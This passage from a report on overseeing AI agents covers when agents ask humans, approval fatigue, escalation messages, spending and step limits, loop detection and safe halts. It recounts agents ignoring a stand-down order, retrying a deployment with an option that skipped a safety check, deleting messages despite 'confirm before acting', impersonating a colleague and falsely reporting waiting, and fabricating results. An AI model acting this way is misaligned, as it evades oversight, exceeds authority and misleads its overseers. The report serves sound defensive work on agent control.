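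Newer models do far better on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. On its leaderboard as of December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, apparently measured as pass@3. Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both domains in the paper, so the new models' scores can be compared only with other leaderboard scores. The best score there is still about double that of Opus 4.6, and the paper's claim that no frontier model recovers more than a fraction of its full performance is out of date. The remaining gap is hard to estimate without full-information scores for the new models.

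### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed deployment data, covering Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The more experienced users also let every action run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

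Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one before it runs, so has less need to interrupt. This explanation fits the data, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

These are the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude:

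| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostics or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
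| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The last three reasons in Claude's column, 36% of its stops, clearly need a person. Some of the others may not, since an agent can often run a test or choose between two reasonable approaches itself. Some of the 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections were probably answers to questions Claude should have asked, though the data doesn't show how many.

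Developers' stated preferences are similar. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. They intervened mainly when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. In one example from *SWE-chat*, a user asked for an edit to a README file and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

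### Approval fatigue

Agents can also stop too often. By default, many harnesses ask the user to approve commands, and users get into the habit of saying yes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is little evidence of habit. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

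The testers worked in a practice environment, where they may have taken less care than they would with their own code. But even early in a session, about 83% of the dangerous commands got through, so fatigue is only part of the problem. People may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

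A clear description doesn't solve the problem either. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group saw a plain-language description of each action before deciding on it, and approved 40% of the seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Some participants may have wanted the extras. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will be more careful when they see fewer prompts.

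An automatic reviewer can take over most routine approvals. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for Codex. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have required a user's approval. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

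Such reviewers are worst at judging whether the user has authorized an action. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. A vague request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorize overwriting a project's history. When consent is unclear, a person still has to decide.

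### An escalation policy

The evidence favors a few substantive questions over a stream of approvals. This policy applies that to a long unattended run:

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Ask if requirements conflict or a necessary fact is missing, after looking for the answer | Experiments with simulated users |
| | Ask before an irreversible action that nobody has clearly authorized | Engineering judgment, supported by a survey |
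| | Ask if the agent is still stuck after changing its method | Experiment with a simulated expert; requiring the change first is judgment |
| | Send routine approvals to an automatic reviewer | Experiment with paid testers |
| 2. Waiting | Block the disputed action and allow only reversible work that doesn't depend on the answer | Engineering judgment |
| 3. Message | Ask for one decision, and give the evidence and the effect of each option | Engineering judgment, supported by damage reports |
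| 4. Recipient | Send it to the person with authority over the decision, with a named backup | Engineering judgment |
| 5. No answer | Never treat silence as approval; try the backup, then save the work and halt | Engineering judgment |

**Trigger.** Not every gap is worth a question. Let q be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, including the delay. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

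qL > c

If a question costs $5 and a wrong date order costs $40 to find and fix, the agent should ask when its guess has more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. If a mistake would corrupt $500 worth of live reservations, the threshold is 1%. Ask-F1 doesn't capture this difference because it gives every missed blocker the same weight. Agents are overconfident, so the harness shouldn't rely only on their own estimates of q. In the date example, when the combined alarm goes off at step 8, the harness could require the agent to name the requirement it can't meet and either show a way around it or ask.

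While an agent waits for a human's answer, the harness has to enforce the pause. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her inbox. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one command may not be enough. In an example from Anthropic, an agent's deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The harness should therefore block the effect itself, such as any change to the live system. The agent can still read files, run tests in a private copy and prepare work that would be useful whatever the human answers.

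A request for help has to make sense on its own, because the recipient may not have looked at the run for hours. It should state the task, the obstacle, what the agent has tried, the options, and whether each option can be reversed. It should also let the recipient give an answer that isn't listed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents separates simple confirmation from a "return of control", in which a person can change the proposed action or add context.

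**Recipient.** The person who started the run may not have the authority to change a requirement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends reviewers who have the expertise to judge the output and who don't benefit from approving it. Reviewers also have limited attention, which *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models as a budget that each request uses up, so asking more can make oversight worse. At OpenAI, according to *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over parallel agents. If those agents took 100 actions an hour, then at the rates in the Codex snapshot each of these users would get about 430 approval requests a day without automatic review and about two with it.

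The message should give a deadline. If no one answers by then, the question goes to the backup. If the backup doesn't answer either, the harness saves the work and ends the run. Claude Code has a comparable rule for blocked actions. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, or terminates if it is running unattended. Ending the run can interrupt work that a late answer would have put back on track, but the run can resume from the saved state.

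When the person answers, the harness should add the answer and the reason for it to the standing instructions, so that context compression can't remove them. The agent should also test the result, because the person may be wrong, as the users in the conflicting-edit experiments were.

### A sample message

In the original date example, the agent shouldn't ask anyone, because it can check the customer's country and pass both tests. Suppose instead that the booking system doesn't record the country and the function receives only the date. Tests A and B then give it identical input and expect different results, so no change to the function alone can satisfy both. After trying each order once, the agent could send this to the owner of the booking system:

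> **How should we read the date 03/04/2026? Please answer by 3 p.m.**
>
> The agent's task is to make test A pass without breaking anything else. Test A expects March 4 (American customer), but test B expects April 3 (British customer). Both send the function the same text, and the booking system doesn't record the customer's country. The agent tried both readings: only A passes with the month first, and only B passes with the day first.
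>
> The options are:
>
> 1. Record each customer's country. Both tests can pass, but this changes the shared customer database, and existing customers will need a country added.
> 2. Read the month first for everyone. British customers' dates will be wrong, and test B will have to change. We can reverse the code change, but not bookings already made on the wrong day.
> 3. Keep the day first for everyone. This needs no code change, but American customers' dates will stay wrong, wrong bookings will continue, and test A will have to change.
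> 4. Something else (please describe).
>
> The function currently reads the day first, as it did at the start. All edits are in a private copy, and the live system is unchanged. While waiting, the agent will only list the places that use this function.
>
> If there is no reply by 3 p.m., the question goes to the backup owner. If there is still no reply by 5 p.m., the run will save its notes and stop. None of the options will go ahead without an answer.

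The message doesn't recommend an option because the owner might accept the recommendation without thinking the decision through. For a low-stakes choice, the time a recommendation saves may justify that risk.

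## Halts enforced from outside the agent

A stuck agent may neither stop nor ask for help, so something outside the model has to be able to end the run. An instruction in the prompt can't do this reliably. The agent in the university lab acknowledged an order to stand down, then installed the tool anyway. A hard limit is a number that software checks before each action. Once the run reaches it, the software blocks the next action, whatever the model writes.

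### What each limit catches and misses

| Limit | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Loops of many short actions | A single very expensive action, or work that the agent passes to helper agents with their own step counts |
| Time | Commands that hang and waits that never end | Fast loops, which can do their damage in minutes |
| Tokens | Long histories that the harness sends to the model again at every step | Charges for servers, paid data and other tools |
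| Spending | Expensive runs, whatever the cause | Cheap but harmful actions, such as deleting files, and charges that arrive late |
| Calls per minute | Fast loops | Slow loops |

A loop detector can trigger a halt well before any of these limits. The limits are for the loops that it misses.

Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) recounts a case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that shows how much the choice of limit matters. Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) takes its title from the same case. A global financial-services company gave an agent direct read and write access to its internal billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent's formatting tool failed on a record with a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the agent kept trying to force a correction.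 In under an hour, without being attacked, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

That is roughly $3.33 per call and four calls per second. If the calls were evenly spaced over an hour and cost the same, these limits would have stopped the agent at very different points:

| Limit | Time until the halt | Cost by then |
|---|---|---|
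| 8 hours | Not reached | $50,000 |
| 1,000 calls | 4 minutes | $3,300 |
| 200 calls in any one minute | 48 seconds | $670 |
| $100 | 7 seconds | $100 |

The limit on calls per minute works here only because exceeding it ends the run. If the harness instead slowed the agent to 60 calls a minute, the agent would still spend $12,000 an hour.

Even the $100 limit allows 30 calls, and each could damage a live database. Churchill therefore also recommends giving agents the narrowest access the job requires. If an agent can only propose corrections to a ledger, and a person or a second check applies them, a loop can waste money but can't disrupt transactions.

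A spending limit also has to count money that the run has committed but not yet spent. Let S be the amount spent so far, R the most that the calls in progress could cost, c the most that the next call could cost, and B the limit. The harness should allow the next call only if

S + R + c ≤ B

Leaving out R is harmless when a single agent makes one call at a time, but not when agents work in parallel. Suppose 20 agents share a $100 budget, and each sees that the group has spent $95. If each then starts a $5 call, the final bill is $195.

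### Limits that halt and alerts that report

An alert tells someone that a run has crossed a threshold, but the run continues. If it loses r dollars per second, the loss after the problem begins is

loss = r × (time until the alert + time until someone orders a halt + time until the halt takes effect)

The accounting agent spent about $14 per second. If an alert had gone out after one minute, someone had taken ten minutes to read it and order a halt, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the loss would have been about $9,700. Most of that loss would have come from the wait for a person, which a hard limit removes.

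The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, which set out its halting arrangements on November 18, 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), its research jobs stop producing model output within 35 seconds of an order. At the accounting agent's pace, that delay would allow about 146 more calls and cost $490. The figure excludes the time before the order, when an alert has to be raised and someone has to acknowledge it. That can take far longer, especially at night. OpenAI avoids this wait in one situation: its monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects internet access.

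Some alerts come too late to help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that Amazon spent $1.8 million on an AI coding project and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. If the spending was steady, it was about $12,000 a day, or $500 an hour, a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate. A daily alert would have prevented most of that loss if someone had read it, but would have been useless for the accounting agent.

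A limit can also turn into an alert by accident. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, discovered what his agent had spent in a weekend. The agent paid from a prepaid wallet, which can serve as a hard limit, but *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) explains that Jenkins had set the wallet to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Nothing in this setup would have ended the run. Jenkins considered the loss annoying but small, and an occasional bill of that size may be worth paying for an agent that never stops halfway through useful work.

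An agent can keep working past its step limit if the harness restarts it with a fresh count after each halt. The limit should therefore cover the whole task, including restarts and helper agents.

Alerts and hard limits work best together. An alert at 60% of the budget, for example, gives a person time to extend a promising run before the limit ends it. If nobody responds, the limit still stops the run.

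### Searching code for loops without a limit

Developers sometimes set a limit that doesn't cover the loop they are worried about. Suppose a reviewing agent sends work back to a writing agent, which may take up to ten turns on each revision. Each revision ends within ten turns, but the two agents can continue forever if nothing limits the number of reviews.

IAL-Scan, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* introduced in July 2026, looks for such gaps in an agent's source code before anyone runs it. The name refers to "infinite agentic loops". It works in four stages:

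1. It extracts the model calls, tool calls, loop conditions, limits and changes to stored history from the code.
2. It connects them in a graph that shows what can lead to what. This includes links that don't appear as loops in the code, such as a framework that automatically passes each tool result back to the model.
3. It finds every part of the graph where execution can return to where it began, and keeps those that make costly calls or add to the history on each pass.
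4. It checks whether a limit covers the entire cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output.

One of the confirmed cases is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published as a template for developers. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a message asking for a real output and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of retries, and each one makes the prompt longer and the next call more expensive.

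The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects built with eight agent frameworks. The graph search found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the program had missed. The most common problem, with 17 cases, was retrying without limit after an error, which is also how the accounting agent's loop began. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

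Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed when they checked alerts from two other detection methods, even though they ran those methods only on the 264 projects that IAL-Scan had already flagged as suspicious. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 cycles.

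"Confirmed" here means that reviewers found a cycle in the code with no effective limit, not that they saw an agent run out of control. The scan doesn't check for agents that waste all their allowed steps. It can show that a limit is missing, but choosing a good limit requires data from real runs.

### A safe halt, step by step

The simplest way to halt an agent is to kill its process, but this can leave its work in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Suppose an agent is converting the dates in 1,000 live reservations to a new format and emailing each customer. It has converted 412 and is sending the next email when it reaches its spending limit. The steps below for halting it are largely engineering judgment, but there is evidence for several of the risks they address.

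The harness should first block new actions, because saved state is of little use if the agent is still changing things. It should block them where they take effect, by refusing tool calls and withdrawing the agent's access to the booking system. The block also has to cover helper agents, queued retries and background jobs, which may keep running after the main process stops, so the harness needs a list of everything the run has started. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system called Control Room, announced on November 9, 2026, that tracks and stops AI workloads.

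The harness then has to deal with actions already in progress. It can end a file search immediately, since a search changes nothing. It should usually let a short database write finish, because interrupting the write could leave a record half changed. Every action still needs a deadline, after which the harness ends it by force. The harness should immediately end any action that is doing serious damage.

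Ending a call by force can leave its outcome unknown. If the email service has received the request but the harness closes the connection before the reply arrives, the customer may or may not get the email. Trying again risks sending it twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. The harness should record the email as "unknown" and leave it for later.

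Once all activity has stopped, the harness saves the state of the run. The record should include the conversation, the files, the budget used, the reason for the halt, and every outside effect, marked as done, not done or unknown. This record also provides the facts for the message to a human.

A run's record must show that the run was halted. In 26 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, a model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Anyone who saw only that answer would have thought the agents had finished and answered incorrectly.

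The harness can then reverse partial changes. It should first save the evidence of what went wrong, because a reversal can destroy it. Restoring files in a private copy is easy. For changes in outside systems, the harness may need a compensating action, such as a refund for a mistaken charge, and that action can fail too. The harness cannot unsend the emails. Restoring a full backup of the booking system would also erase any changes customers had made since, so the harness should reverse only the agent's own 412 changes, or it could leave them in place until a person decides whether to finish the conversion.

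Wang and colleagues describe another run in which stopping the agent would not have been enough. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A step limit or loop detector could have ended the waiting after a few turns, but the account would still have had the wrong name. Restoring the agent's own history to an earlier point wouldn't have corrected the name either.

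Delaying outside effects can reduce the need for reversals. Cordon, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, holds these effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. If the booking agent's emails had still been in an outbox when the agent reached its limit, the harness could have deleted them.

The last step is to set conditions for resuming. An agent restored to an earlier point may not know what it did afterward and may do it again. A security study of five agent frameworks, cited by Wang and colleagues, demonstrated a double payment of this kind. Services often prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, an identifier that marks two requests as the same one. In the LIMBO benchmark, adding a key to every write lowered the share of duplicates from 28% to 4%. However, a restored agent may word its request differently, and a key calculated from the wording would then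 not match. A key based on the intended effect, such as "date notice for reservation 413", is safer.

Before the booking agent resumes, the harness should check with the email service whether the last message was sent, and someone should find and fix the cause of the overspending. A person should also approve any new budget, because a budget that resets automatically only pauses the agent. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes a stricter condition for its own work, which is to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

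### Which controls reach which errors

A halt can end a loop without correcting the mistake behind it. In their November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first error that led to the failure. They then judged which kinds of control would have both observed that error and reached the part of the system it affected. The last column counts the runs in which a control was the most direct remedy:

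| Control | Errors reached, of 95 | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 70 | 11 |
| Task requirements fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Rules on permitted actions | 30 | 3 |
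| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 1 | 0 |

Rules for ending stalled runs, which most closely match loop detectors and hard limits, covered 40% of the errors. These rules tend to act late. In the 88 runs where the researchers could measure timing in steps, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the median gap between that error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run.

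The best control depends on the error. In 25 runs, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never performed. A rule that rejects any fact without a recorded source would have caught most of these. In 10 other runs, the agent in charge garbled the task or substituted a different one when briefing its team. The team could then work competently on the wrong question, and only a comparison with the original requirements would reveal the mistake. When an agent misreads a page or a tool result, the natural remedy is to check the environment again before acting.

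Detecting a loop doesn't identify the error that led to it either, because a detector would raise the same alarm whatever the error was. Of the 33 runs in which agents repeated steps, 17 began with a poor decision, seven with a fabrication and six with a misread or ignored observation.

Checkpoints address only one error in the table, probably because they can't detect anything by themselves. If something else had found the error, restoring the agent to the point just before it would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. The person who resumes a halted run therefore usually has to change something first.

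In 29 of these runs, an error was flagged, but no response fully removed it. Magentic-One's lead agent often detected a loop and made a new plan, but it kept the mistaken assumption that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate why correcting errors matters. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without correction, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of removing an existing error, about 60% survive. The probabilities are invented, but the model illustrates how much an alarm can help when it leads to a repair.

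The counts in the table are best read as upper limits, because Claude annotated every run in hindsight and the researchers did not rerun any agents with the controls in place. A judge with the right evidence can still miss the error, as the judges of Advani's customer-service runs often did.

The study also provides little evidence about damage to outside systems, because agents changed shared resources in only 3 of the 95 runs. Rules on permitted actions would probably rank much higher for agents like the one in the accounting case, which was allowed to write to live financial data.
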